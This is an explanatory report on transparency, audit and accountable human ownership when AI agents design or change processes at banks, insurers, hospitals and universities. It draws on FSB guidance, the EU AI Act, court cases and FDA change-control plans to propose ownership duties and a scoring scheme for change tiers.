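# Transparency, audit and human oversight when AI systems deploy new processes in finance, healthcare and education

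## What it means for an AI system to deploy a process

A *process* is a repeatable procedure an institution uses to handle cases, including its rules, steps, thresholds and hand-offs. Banks, insurers, hospitals and universities do most of their work through such processes. People have usually designed them, even when software applied them. AI systems have now begun to design and launch some too, such as a rule for stopping card payments, a route for approving medical treatment or a workflow for marking essays.

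The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial authorities, describes one such case in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a consultation report published on 10 June 2026. A large bank built an AI agent to look for new kinds of fraud. An *AI agent* is an AI system that plans steps and uses software tools to pursue a goal. This one runs continuously, rates the severity of suspicious patterns, analyses their context and drafts detection rules to intercept them. The bank's fraud analytics team reviews and approves every rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped create or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules. The Board says it also contributed to a drop of more than 20% in fraud losses between the first half of the bank's 2025 financial year and the same period a year later.

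It is unclear how much of the fall in losses is due to the agent. The Board does not name the bank, but it is very probably Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which has published matching figures about an agent of its own. When it announced the agent in April, CommBank (2026) credited the fall to its "fraud detection technology", which covers much more than one agent. In February, CommBank (2026) had attributed the same fall to its AI methods in general. A description of those methods published that month (CommBank, 2026) mentioned a partnership that uses human-sounding bots to keep scammers talking. CommBank dates the fall to July–December 2025, but the Board's case study gives no start date for the agent. The trade publication IT Brief Australia noted that the bank had not disclosed whether the agent had measurably changed scam losses or false positives, which are genuine payments that a rule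 wrongly flags.

The bank's figures therefore do not isolate the agent's effect, which could be large or close to nothing. Nor would a fall in losses show that the rules are good, because a bank can cut fraud by stopping more payments of every kind. The three-quarters figure is more informative. "Helped create or update" may cover anything from a complete draft to a small edit, but it means that an AI system has contributed to most of the rules this bank applies to card payments.

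### Deciding a case and changing how cases are handled

A *process change* is a new process, or an alteration to an existing one, that affects how the institution handles later cases. If an AI model wrongly declines one card payment, it inconveniences one customer. An agent makes a process change if it writes a rule to stop large first payments to newly registered merchants. If that rule is wrong about a certain kind of honest shop, it will keep stopping those shops' customers until a person notices the pattern, traces it to the rule and withdraws the rule.

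A little arithmetic shows what is at stake. Let *n* be the number of cases a day that pass through the process, *e* the share that the change causes the institution to handle wrongly, *d* the days until someone notices and *f* the further days until someone fixes it. Then

wrongly handled cases = *n* × *e* × (*d* + *f*).

CommBank processes more than 20 million payments on an average day. At that volume, a rule that wrongly stopped one payment in 100,000 would stop 200 a day. A reviewer who checked 1,000 payments at random would have about a 99% chance of finding none of the wrongly stopped ones. Sampling only the payments that the new rule stopped would expose the fault much sooner, but the bank can do this only if it has recorded which rule stopped each payment.

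Several controls that institutions use act on a particular term of this formula. In a *shadow run*, the new process runs beside the old one without its outputs taking effect, so staff can estimate *e* before it harms anyone. A *staged release* applies the new process to a small share of cases first and expands it only if results stay within set limits, which keeps *n* small while staff gather evidence. *Rollback* means returning to the previous process and correcting what the new one did. Switching back quickly shortens *f* but does not help customers the rule has already turned away. The Financial Stability Board also warns that recovery and rollback can be difficult or impossible for some forms of AI.

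The term *d* is the hardest to control, because the people who suffer the error are badly placed to recognise it. Each sees only one refusal, which looks like an isolated mistake. Errors by individual clerks also tend to be spread across many kinds of people, whereas a faulty rule repeatedly affects the same kind, so a small group may bear nearly all of the harm while the overall error rate looks acceptable. The evidence can also become unreliable. The Financial Stability Board describes how biased outcomes generate new data that influences later decisions. In the fraud example, a bank that blocks a payment may never learn whether it was genuine. If its systems count the block as fraud prevented, the agent drafts its next rule from a record that appears to confirm the last one.

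The line between deciding a case and changing a process is not always clear. The same report describes an insurer that receives about 4,000 requests a month for preliminary underwriting assessments. Staff used to take one to three days to draft each assessment. An AI system now does it in about 45 seconds, and the underwriting team reviews the draft. Each draft concerns a single client, but a change to the system's instructions would alter every draft in the following month, so it counts as a process change. A new version of the underlying model also counts, because it might have the same effect even if nobody at the insurer had changed a rule.

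An AI system that only decides cases can repeat a flaw as consistently as a written rule can. The institution accepted that repetition when it installed the system, and the installation was itself a process change. The useful test for whether an AI system is deploying a process is therefore whether its action changes how the next case will be handled. The form of the action, such as writing a rule, retraining a model or moving a threshold, matters much less.

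### Degrees of authority

An institution can give an AI agent more or less power over its processes. Four degrees cover most arrangements.

| Degree | What the AI agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Drafts a process change | Decide whether to adopt it, and install it themselves |
| Deploy after approval | Drafts the change, and installs it once a person agrees | Approve or refuse each change |
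| Deploy within limits | Installs changes of an agreed kind without asking each time | Set the limits, watch the results and rule on anything outside them |
| Deploy freely | Selects, installs and revises changes | Examine results afterwards, if at all |

The bank's fraud agent falls under either "propose" or "deploy after approval". Staff approve each rule before implementation, but the Financial Stability Board does not specify whether a person or the agent then installs it. Unlike an agent that can only draft rules, one that installs them needs permission to write to live systems, and a software fault or an attacker could use that permission without anyone's approval.

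"Deploy within limits" depends on change tiers and a pre-approved change plan. A *change tier* is a class of process changes that share the same permission rule. A *pre-approved change plan* is a document that lists the changes allowed without fresh permission and the tests each must pass. A bank might let the agent adjust, within a fixed range, the point at which customers receive a warning message, but still send any rule that blocks a payment to the fraud team. People have then approved a type of change, but may never review the individual changes made under it.

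Finance already has terms for human involvement that overlap with this scale. The Financial Stability Board distinguishes "human-in-the-loop", where a person approves every decision, from "human-on-the-loop", where a person intervenes periodically or when necessary, and "human-in-command", where people set the extent of the AI's autonomy and its guardrails. These terms only roughly fit process changes. In the Board's example of a human in the loop, the person approving a health insurance claim sees that claim, whereas a person who approves a rule sees none of the cases it will later apply to. "Human-in-the-loop" can therefore describe two quite different levels of protection, so a drafter who uses the term should specify what the human looks at.

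Whatever the degree, each process needs an *accountable owner*, the named person in the institution who answers for it, whoever or whatever designed it. The Board's June draft had suggested adapting staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees", a phrase that could lead people to think an agent can take the blame. The Board dropped the line from its final guidance of 15 October, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

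There is little good data on how much authority institutions have handed over to AI systems. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) cites research by the publisher's own survey arm, which found that 95% of large financial services firms had widely deployed or embedded newer AI tools in data and technology processes. The article gives no sample size. Separate PYMNTS research on financial services firms found 25% adoption for a narrower task, connecting software systems so that they can exchange data and instructions. The gap suggests that adoption figures depend heavily on what the survey asks. Neither figure distinguishes firms whose analysts query a database through a chatbot from firms whose agents install rules, and neither covers hospitals or universities.

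The Financial Stability Board gives a qualitative account of adoption, based on surveys and authorities' contact with industry. Banks are moving quickly in operations and risk management and more cautiously in core financial decisions. Insurers are making growing use of AI in claims handling, and there is little evidence so far of generative AI trading with full autonomy. In the Board's case studies, the insurer with the 45-second drafts also used an AI tool to write six million lines of code in 2025, and around 80% of its developers adopted the tool. Because code sets thresholds and routes cases, an institution could acquire many AI-written process changes without having approved anything it would call an agent.

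### Transparency, auditability and human oversight

Policies often run these three words together, but a process can have any one of the properties without the others.

*Transparency* means that the people a process affects, the staff who work with it and the regulators who supervise it can find out that it exists, what part an AI system played in making it and broadly how it treats cases. A university might use an AI agent to decide which essays go to a second marker, and make the process transparent by publishing a clear page about it. But suppose the software overwrites its old settings each time the agent adjusts them, and no staff can pause the workflow during the marking season. A student who reads the page still cannot establish whether the process worked that way for her essay in March, and she has nobody to ask who could change the result.

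Overwriting the settings destroyed the process's *auditability*. An auditable process leaves enough evidence for an examiner to work out afterwards what happened without relying on the word of the people who ran it. This evidence, the *audit record*, shows what the AI changed, on what inputs, under whose permission and with what effect. It makes possible an *independent audit*, an examination by people who neither built nor run the process and do not report to those who do. A bank might keep such a record for every fraud rule and still tell customers nothing, while its agent launches rules overnight that no one has the power to stop before the monthly review. Some of this secrecy would be reasonable, since publishing the rules would also inform fraudsters. The bank could tell its regulator more than it tells the public, so a duty of transparency has to specify who is entitled to know what.

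*Human oversight* means that people can change or stop what the process does, and that they use this power when they should. In practice it takes the form of *human review*, which is examination by a person who has the information, time and authority to change or stop the outcome. The Financial Stability Board adds incentive to this list. Incentive matters because a reviewer judged only on speed will soon learn to agree with the process. An insurer could have an experienced nurse read every refusal from a new AI-designed approval route and overturn the bad ones. If she keeps no notes and patients are never told about the route, the insurer has oversight but not transparency or auditability, and it loses the oversight when she leaves.

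Oversight is also the easiest of the three to have only on paper. The Board's list of misconceptions about AI includes the assumption that human involvement ensures effective oversight. One reason it doesn't is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. If a fraud team approved every rule its agent drafted, week after week, the agent would formally be at "deploy after approval" but would in practice be deploying freely.

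### The frame of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies across all three sectors, and this report takes much of its legal vocabulary from it. The Act assigns duties by role. The *provider* is the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer* is the institution that uses the system in its own work. A hospital that buys a triage tool is a deployer. An institution that builds an agent in-house and puts it into service under its own name can be both provider and deployer, with the duties of both.

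The Act also sorts AI systems by use and reserves its heaviest duties, on matters such as record-keeping and human oversight, for high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by the product-safety laws listed in Annex I, which include those on medical devices, and that requires a third-party conformity assessment. Systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas according to the unofficial guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, are also high-risk unless they pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that relies on this exception must document its assessment before release, and authorities can ask to see it.

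The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended Article 113 of the AI Act to postpone the main high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Legislators said they did this because technical standards and national assessment arrangements were running late. According to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, duties that already applied remain in place, and the transparency obligations have generally applied since 2 August 2026.

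Two features of this frame limit how far it applies to AI systems that change processes. The first is that Annex III covers systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, as Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). An agent that helps write most of a bank's card-fraud rules could therefore fall outside the high-risk class, even though its errors would stop honest people's payments.

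The other limit is that the Act regulates the AI system, not the process that the system alters. The amended text does name agentic AI, but in a list of codes that determines which kinds of system an assessment body may examine. Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the new dates, unless their designs change significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Suppose a private bank installs an agent in November 2027 to write and revise its credit-scoring rules. The agent might remake the bank's lending process every month while its own design stayed the same. On a literal reading, the high-risk duties would not apply to it, and the article does not specify whether a new process can count as a change in the system's design.

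## Naming the people who answer for the process

The AI Act assigns its duties to providers and deployers, which are nearly always organisations. They can pay fines, but they need a person who can read a draft rule and refuse to launch it. If nobody knows beforehand who that person is, the institution will have to find one after something has gone wrong, when everyone involved has a reason to blame someone else.

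### How responsibility slips away

Suppose an AI agent designs a new process for approving treatment at a health insurer, and the process wrongly refuses treatment to a group of patients. The nurse who confirmed the refusals followed the recommendation on her screen, partly out of automation bias and partly because her manager expected forty files an hour. The manager relied on the vendor, which had tested the agent. The vendor relied on its contract, which required the insurer to check every output before using it, a task the insurer had given to the nurse. These accounts may all be accurate, but none identifies a person who decided that the process was fit to use.

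An outcome for which no individual is responsible is known as a *responsibility gap*. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, describe a version that arises when many AI agents share the work. The three researchers, from the AI laboratory of the bank Santander, consider lending agents that each estimate an applicant's creditworthiness and then subtract a margin for uncertainty. Leaving out random error,

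score = estimate − *λ* × *s*,

where *s* is the uncertainty of the estimate and *λ* is the agent's degree of caution. To take invented numbers, let two equally creditworthy applicants both have an estimate of 70, and let *λ* be 1. The applicant with a long credit history has an *s* of 4 and scores 66. The applicant with hardly any history has an *s* of 12 and scores 58. With a threshold of 60, the agent refuses only the second. It still passes a check that equal scores lead to equal decisions, as does every other agent built the same way, yet the bank as a whole approves fewer people with short histories.

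One such agent would produce the same disparity by itself, so the example is weak evidence about agents acting together, but it is relevant to ownership. If the bank appoints an owner for each agent but nobody for the process as a whole, every owner can truthfully report that their agent passed, and nobody has to answer for the pattern of lending. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues also cite a proof that testing a sequential group decision procedure for responsibility gaps is Π₃-complete, which means nobody knows an efficient way to do it for large procedures. This matters little for a five-step process, but a bank with hundreds of agents would do better to assign responsibility when it designs a process than to look for gaps later.

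Small departments can also lose track of who owns a process. GFMA (2026), a trade association for large banks and capital-markets firms, noted in its July reply to the Financial Stability Board's draft that business users increasingly build or configure AI tools themselves, using software that needs little or no programming. A claims team could deploy a process this way without realising it.

### The moral crumple zone

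In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined several well-known accidents in automated systems and the press coverage of them. The accidents included the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of an Air France airliner in 2009. She argued that responsibility may fall wrongly on a person who had little control over what the system did. She named this after the crumple zone that protects a car's driver. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest operator.

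EPIC's summary adds that this can happen by accident or on purpose. An institution may add a human reviewer to an AI process because it wants better decisions, but doing so also gives it someone to blame. The University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’* summarizes an earlier talk in which Elish responded to the common reassurance that a "human in the loop" can always overrule the machine. She said that shared control is more complicated in practice, especially when it comes to deciding who is accountable.

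She chose cases that were already notorious, so they show that the pattern occurs but not how often. The idea can also be used to excuse too much. Whether someone was a crumple zone depends on what they could see and change at the time, so a reviewer who had the evidence, an hour to read it and the power to stop the launch should answer for ignoring it.

### What courts and inquiries decided

The Horizon scandal fits Elish's account closely. From 1999 the state-owned Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches across the UK. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office generally held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch liable for it, even though sub-postmasters could neither inspect nor correct the system. Courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting. In December 2019 the High Court found, in *Bates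 v Post Office*, that software faults had caused false shortfalls on many occasions and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in May 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed hundreds more.

English criminal law made their position worse. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. After Parliament repealed that requirement, the courts reverted to a common-law presumption that a machine works correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the evidence that defendants needed to rebut it. The presumption still stood in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on changing it, but the law may have changed since. Whatever the law, an institution has no good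 reason to apply the same presumption in its own complaints procedure, because customers don't have the records they would need to rebut it.

Australia's Robodebt scheme put the burden of proof on the people it affected. Between 2015 and 2019 the government used the scheme to reclaim welfare payments, often by averaging a person's annual income over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned 26,000 Australian dollars in half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those for which she had truthfully reported nothing. Officials treated the difference as a debt unless she could disprove it, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

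The Royal Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It traced the failure to ministers and senior officials. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet left out this advice. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct 97 times in all. This was nearly five years after the government stopped relying on averaging, and officials who had left the service could not be penalised under the code.

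Robodebt is better evidence for making someone write down their reasons than for a responsibility gap. An owner who had to explain in a signed document why the scheme was lawful would have had to deal with the 2014 advice or conceal it under their own name. The scheme was hardly a responsibility gap in the strict sense, because people had chosen the simple arithmetic it ran on, and some of them knew about the legal problem.

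In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the company named no employee as responsible for its chatbot's answer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said that a passenger could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. It argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal thought this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

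The tribunal rejected the argument in February 2024. It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a fixed page or the chatbot. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and had not explained why customers should trust one part of its site more than another. Moffatt won about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision concerned one wrong answer to one customer and does not bind other courts. But its reasoning would probably also apply to an AI-designed process, since an institution that runs a process has adopted it as its own way of working.

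### How the UK ties duties to named managers

*Moffatt* settled who had to pay the customer but not who inside the airline should have checked the chatbot. UK financial regulation deals with that kind of question through the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms.

Under the regime, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises conduct, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, draw up a list of senior management functions, such as chief executive, chief risk officer and head of operations. A firm generally needs a regulator's approval before someone takes up one of these functions. Its application includes a *statement of responsibilities*, which sets out what that person is in charge of. Larger firms also keep a map of how all the statements fit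 together. In July 2025, the Treasury and the regulators proposed to lighten parts of this procedure, so a firm should check the current requirements.

If the firm later breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the manager who was responsible for that activity at the time. Under the "reasonable steps" test, the regulator must prove that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or end the breach. A manager who ordered proper tests, asked about the weak results and acted on the answers has a good defence even if the process failed.

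Relying too heavily on a supplier is a poor defence for a manager. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform built by an IT company in its parent group, and many customers could not get into their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 under a conduct rule that requires managers to take reasonable steps. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised the supplier properly, and had not done enough to test the supplier's assurances that it was ready. An owner who launches an AI-designed process on the basis of a vendor's test report is in much the same position.

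The regime has no separate function for AI. The FCA explained in its *AI Update* of April 2024 that the senior manager who runs an activity is responsible for the AI used in it, while the head of operations is responsible for technology and the chief risk officer for risk controls. An AI-written fraud rule could therefore fall within the responsibilities of all three. The firm has to decide which of them answers for the rule, and the statements of responsibilities are the obvious place to record that decision.

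In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, which it thought exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm. It asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance the FCA expects from senior managers over harm caused through AI. The regulators' first replies were cautious. The FCA promised to review the report, having already said that it planned no AI-specific rules because its existing framework sufficed. The Bank said it had already taken steps to assess the risks.

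The Committee has the better case on senior managers. "Reasonable steps" is an open standard whose meaning comes from guidance and past cases, and the cases so far concern matters such as TSB's platform. The FCA reasonably worries that detailed rules would date quickly, but worked examples of what a careful manager asks before a launch need not mention any particular technology.

### Why the Board dropped "synthetic employees"

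The Financial Stability Board's June draft ends a list of controls by suggesting that firms treat AI agents as "synthetic employees". The Board seems to have had in mind the ordinary ways employers control staff, such as identity checks, access rights and supervision. The same list makes clear that institutions and individuals keep ultimate accountability even when machines do most of the monitoring.

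GFMA objected to the label in July. It accepted that some controls on agents may resemble those on employees, but it wanted firms to concentrate on accountability, traceability and oversight in proportion to risk. The final guidance replaced the suggestion with a warning that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, CNA reported. The Board attributed its changes on agentic AI to feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest in the technology and the distinct risks and controls involved. CNA reported no separate reason for removing this phrase, so GFMA's letter may have been decisive or only one of several complaints.

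The replacement wording best shows what was wrong with the comparison. A manager can give an employee a loosely worded instruction and expect her to see that "reduce fraud losses" does not mean "block every payment". An agent may not draw that inference. An approved agent may also not stay the same, since the final guidance, as quoted by PYMNTS, notes that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if they gain new tools or receive new prompts. Employment also relies partly on consequences. An employee can lose her job or professional licence, but an agent has nothing comparable to lose. A bank can still give each agent an identifier, limited access and a supervisor, as long as it treats the supervisor as the one accountable.

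### Five duties to write into policy

The wording in italics below is a draft for an institution to adapt. The first duty fixes who answers.

*The institution names one accountable owner for each process, from its first step to its outcome, and does not run a process that has no owner.*

The owner may delegate the work but stays answerable for the result. If several agents contribute to a lending process, one person answers for the overall pattern of approvals and refusals. This prevents the problem in the lending example above, where each agent's owner could report a pass while no one answered for the overall pattern.

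A named owner can become a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. The institution can guard against this by recording, alongside the owner's duties, their powers to refuse a launch, pause the process, and order and pay for tests. If the finance director refuses to fund a shadow run, the record should show it, and the finance director should answer for it. The owner also needs to hear about problems from people with no stake in the launch. The Financial Stability Board's draft would keep audit, risk management and testing separate from the development team for this reason.

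Some senior people will still refuse the role. British banks have kept filling their top posts since 2016, but that does not show how many good candidates stayed away. Judging owners by whether they took reasonable steps, and not only by results, should make the role tolerable to a careful person. If nobody who understands a process will accept responsibility for it even on those terms, the institution should treat that as a warning about the process and not launch it.

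*Before a process change takes effect, the owner signs an approval that gives, in the owner's own words, the reasons for accepting the change and the results that would lead the owner to withdraw it.*

The owner of a fraud rule might write that it will probably stop 40 genuine payments a day, that this is acceptable because staff can release them within an hour, and that she will withdraw the rule if the number passes 60. A reader can later compare those figures with what happened, which would be impossible if she had written only "Approved in line with policy". The owner should sign again when the agent gains a new tool or the vendor changes the underlying model, because the earlier reasons may no longer hold.

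The Universal Owners Council, another respondent to the Board's consultation, sees particular value in a professional's signature. A professional who signs a piece of work remains answerable for it even if no one can explain the model that helped produce it. This is also how a crumple zone forms, in which a person takes the blame for a system she could not control. An owner who cannot give reasons for signing should therefore not sign. She needs test results she understands and limits she is prepared to defend, even if she does not understand every calculation inside the model.

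Firms will complain about paperwork, and some of their complaints will be fair. GFMA asked the Board not to demand the same documentation for low-risk internal tools as for uses that affect customers. Change tiers address most of this, because the owner signs the pre-approved change plan once for routine changes, and only changes that could do serious harm need separate approval. No wording can stop an owner from asking an AI system to write the reasons, so a colleague from outside the project should occasionally ask the owner to explain the process in conversation, without notes.

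*Neither the institution nor the owner may justify an outcome by pointing out that an AI system recommended it.*

A customer wronged by the process should get a remedy from the institution whatever the AI advised, as Moffatt did. The institution should decide separately whether to discipline the owner, based on whether she took reasonable steps. Doctors often rely properly on laboratory tests, and directors on accountants. The owner may likewise show that she had good grounds for trusting the system, such as tests on similar cases. The AI's recommendation alone carries no weight in either decision.

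The rule needs a limit that protects junior staff. If someone had ninety seconds per file and no power to depart from the recommendation, the blame for following it belongs to whoever set that time limit rather than to them.

*The institution does not use a vendor's AI system in a process unless the contract gives it access to the evidence it needs, notice of changes and a fair division of the cost of putting errors right.*

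The Financial Stability Board's draft lists many of the contract terms, including rights of access, audit and information; provisions for business continuity and termination; and notice of changes to the system. Several customers can share the cost of one audit. Where the vendor controls the settings and the institution cannot roll them back itself, the contract should require the vendor to supply timely information.

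How a vendor and an institution share the cost of a faulty process deserves more attention than it usually gets. Suppose a vendor limits its liability to a year's fees of £200,000, and a faulty process requires the institution to reassess 30,000 cases at £40 each. The vendor would pay at most a sixth of the £1.2 million bill. An indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses, can change that share but not who answers to the customer. The contract should state this plainly so that a later manager doesn't misread it.

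Many institutions lack the power to insist on any of this. GFMA told the Board that firms may have little bargaining power with AI providers, may find it hard to switch and may come to depend on a few suppliers. If large banks have this trouble, a small university will have more. Institutions can negotiate as a group, and one that cannot get the information can test the system more heavily itself or limit it to less important work. The Board's draft accepts that a firm may decide not to use the system if such measures are not enough. GFMA is right that an individual firm cannot end an industry's dependence on a few suppliers. It wants authorities to treat that dependence as a systemic risk, and it points to the UK's framework for overseeing critical third parties as a possible source of information about suppliers.

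*The institution keeps enough trained staff, and a working fallback, to continue the process without the AI.*

An owner who cannot switch the AI off has little real control over the process. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), a summary of the Board's final guidance, lists workforce deskilling as a risk, and the Universal Owners Council proposed treating the upkeep of staff competence as a separate control. Because skills fade without practice, a department could have its staff handle a small sample of cases from start to finish every month without the AI, and record how long they take and how often they go wrong. From these records, the owner can work out how many cases the department could manage if the AI stopped.

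Keeping staff for work that a machine now does reduces the savings that justified the machine, and full manual capacity will often not be feasible. The insurer that drafts its underwriting assessments with AI could not immediately return to having staff write them all, but it could decide in advance which clients come first and keep enough underwriters for those. A large bank cannot inspect its payments by hand at all, so its fallback has to be an older set of fraud rules that the staff understand and have recently tested. The process owner should know how much more fraud the bank would suffer while using those rules.

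## Deciding which changes the AI may make without asking

An owner who has to approve every change an agent proposes will soon have no time to read them properly. Suppose the agent proposes 200 changes a month and the owner gives each one half an hour. That takes 100 hours, and a change that could delay someone's medicine gets the same half hour as a change to the wording of a reminder. Change tiers let the owner spend more of that time on the changes that need it. If 150 of the changes need only a notice afterwards and 40 fall under a pre-approved change plan, the owner can spend 40 hours checking those and six hours on each of the remaining ten.

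### Scoring a change

The harm a bad change can do depends largely on how many people it affects, how badly it could hurt each one, whether the institution can undo it, how new it is, and how much of the institution's systems the AI can reach. The Financial Stability Board's June draft similarly ties the level of human oversight to the materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use of AI. The scale below turns the five factors into points. Its cut-offs are a starting point, and a small college would choose lower ones than a national bank.

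| Factor | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected before the next check | Fewer than 100 | 100 to 10,000 | More than 10,000 |
| Severity for one person | Inconvenience | A real loss of money, time or marks | Serious harm to health, livelihood or qualifications |
| Reversibility | Complete within a day | Partial, or slow | None |
| Novelty | Like earlier changes with known results | A familiar change in a new setting | A new purpose, kind of data or kind of process |
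| The AI's access | Drafts only | Writes to one live system within a fixed range | Writes to several live systems, or without a fixed range |

A change that scores 5 to 7 points needs only a notice afterwards. One that scores 8 to 10 can go ahead if it falls within a pre-approved change plan, and otherwise needs the owner's approval. Any change that scores 11 or more needs approval, as does any change that scores 3 for severity, reversibility or novelty, whatever its total.

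| Proposed change | People | Severity | Reversibility | Novelty | Access | Total | Permission rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank shows its scam warning on payments from £400 instead of £500 (30,000 customers a month) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 | Pre-approved plan |
| A health insurer makes patients renew approval for a rare-disease infusion every three months instead of every year (60 patients) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 | Owner's approval |
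| A university reminds students of an essay deadline five days ahead instead of three (400 students) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 | Notice afterwards |

The insurer's change could have gone into a plan if only its total counted. It affects few people and staff would install it themselves, but a late renewal could cause a patient to miss an infusion and end up in hospital. The bank's change affects 500 times as many people but matters less, because an unnecessary warning delays a customer by a few seconds. The direction of a change also matters. If the agent wanted to raise the amount to £5,000, customers would no longer be warned about some payments large enough to empty some people's accounts, so the change would go to the owner.

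Adding up points is crude because it treats a step from 100 people to 10,000 as equal to a step from inconvenience to real loss, and nothing justifies weighting them equally. Before relying on the scale, the institution can test it by scoring about 30 past changes, including the ones that went wrong. If a change that caused serious trouble would have needed only a notice, the cut-offs are wrong.

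### The FDA's change control plan

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* describes the *predetermined change control plan* used by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as the most developed reference point for changes agreed in advance. The FDA normally requires a manufacturer to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness, which is awkward for software that improves with new data. If the FDA has reviewed and authorised a plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without applying again. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022.

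The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan should contain. The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025, and manufacturers should work from that edition. One hypothetical device in the 2024 text is software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they start to become unstable. Its manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms.

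The first part of the plan, the *description of modifications*, lists each intended change, the reason for it and the performance it should achieve. It also states whether software or a person will install the change, whether every hospital will get the same version and how often updates will come. The FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test.

The *modification protocol* then explains how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It covers four matters:

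- how the manufacturer will collect data and keep test cases separate from training cases;
- how it will retrain the model, and what will trigger retraining;
- which tests the new version must pass, with the pass marks fixed in advance;
- how it will install the update, tell users and monitor the results.

An update to the alarm software passes if it significantly reduces false alarms and lowers sensitivity, the share of real episodes the software detects, by no more than a set margin. If, for example, the original detected 90% of episodes and the margin were two percentage points, the manufacturer would have to show statistically that the new version detects more than 88%. The FDA wants each new version compared with both the original device and the latest version. Without the comparison with the original, five updates could each lose two points and pass, leaving the software detecting only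 80%.

If a change fails its test and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. Baumhardt points out in *Small Change* (2025) that the manufacturer may test again if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. That is reasonable when a test machine breaks down, but it also gives a disappointed team a reason to find such a cause. An institution that copies the rule should have someone outside the team decide whether the cause is unrelated.

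The third part, the *impact assessment*, compares the device after each change with the unchanged device. It weighs each change's benefits against its risks, including unintended bias, and explains how the protocol's tests keep the device safe and effective. It also covers how the changes interact and their combined effect.

The plan covers only the changes it lists. If the retrained alarm software turns out to predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer cannot advertise this without a new application, however good the results, because the plan did not list prediction or provide a way to test it. In another of the FDA's examples, software that analyses skin lesions may run on more smartphones if their cameras meet the plan's minimum specifications. The plan does not cover heat-sensing cameras or a version for patients instead of doctors. Most changes to a device's intended use,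 and nearly all changes to the plan itself, also need a new application.

A listed change can also fall outside the plan if the manufacturer makes it differently from how the plan describes. The FDA gives the example of ventilator software whose manufacturer retrains it as planned but has to use a different standard for what counts as a correct answer. A manufacturer that makes such a change anyway risks seizure of the device or an injunction.

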